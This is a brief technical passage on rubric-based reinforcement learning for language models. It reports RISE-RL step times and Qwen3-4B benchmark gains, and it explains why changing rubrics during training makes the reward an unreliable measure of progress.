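A RISE-RL training step took 6.87 minutes while hints were in use and 3.72 minutes afterwards. On writing tasks, RISE-RL lengthened a run of Qwen3-4B from 17.4 to 21.5 hours and raised the model's average on two benchmarks from 57.11 to 59.44. Ordinary training for about the same time raised the average to 58.22, so about half of the gain could come from training longer. After 24.8 hours of ordinary training, the average had fallen back to 57.23.

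Changing the rubric during training also means that the reward no longer measures progress. In *RARE*, scripts that had full marks on the old criteria averaged 82% on replacements aimed at flaws. If the replaced criteria carry a third of the points, the reward falls by 6 percentage points although the scripts are identical. The reward curve can therefore stay flat while the policy improves, or rise because a revision made a criterion easier. To track how well answers satisfy the criteria over time, a developer has to save the original rubric and grade every checkpoint against it with the same judge. New criteria also have to be saved and applied to every checkpoint, including answers from before they were written, so that their curves have a starting point.
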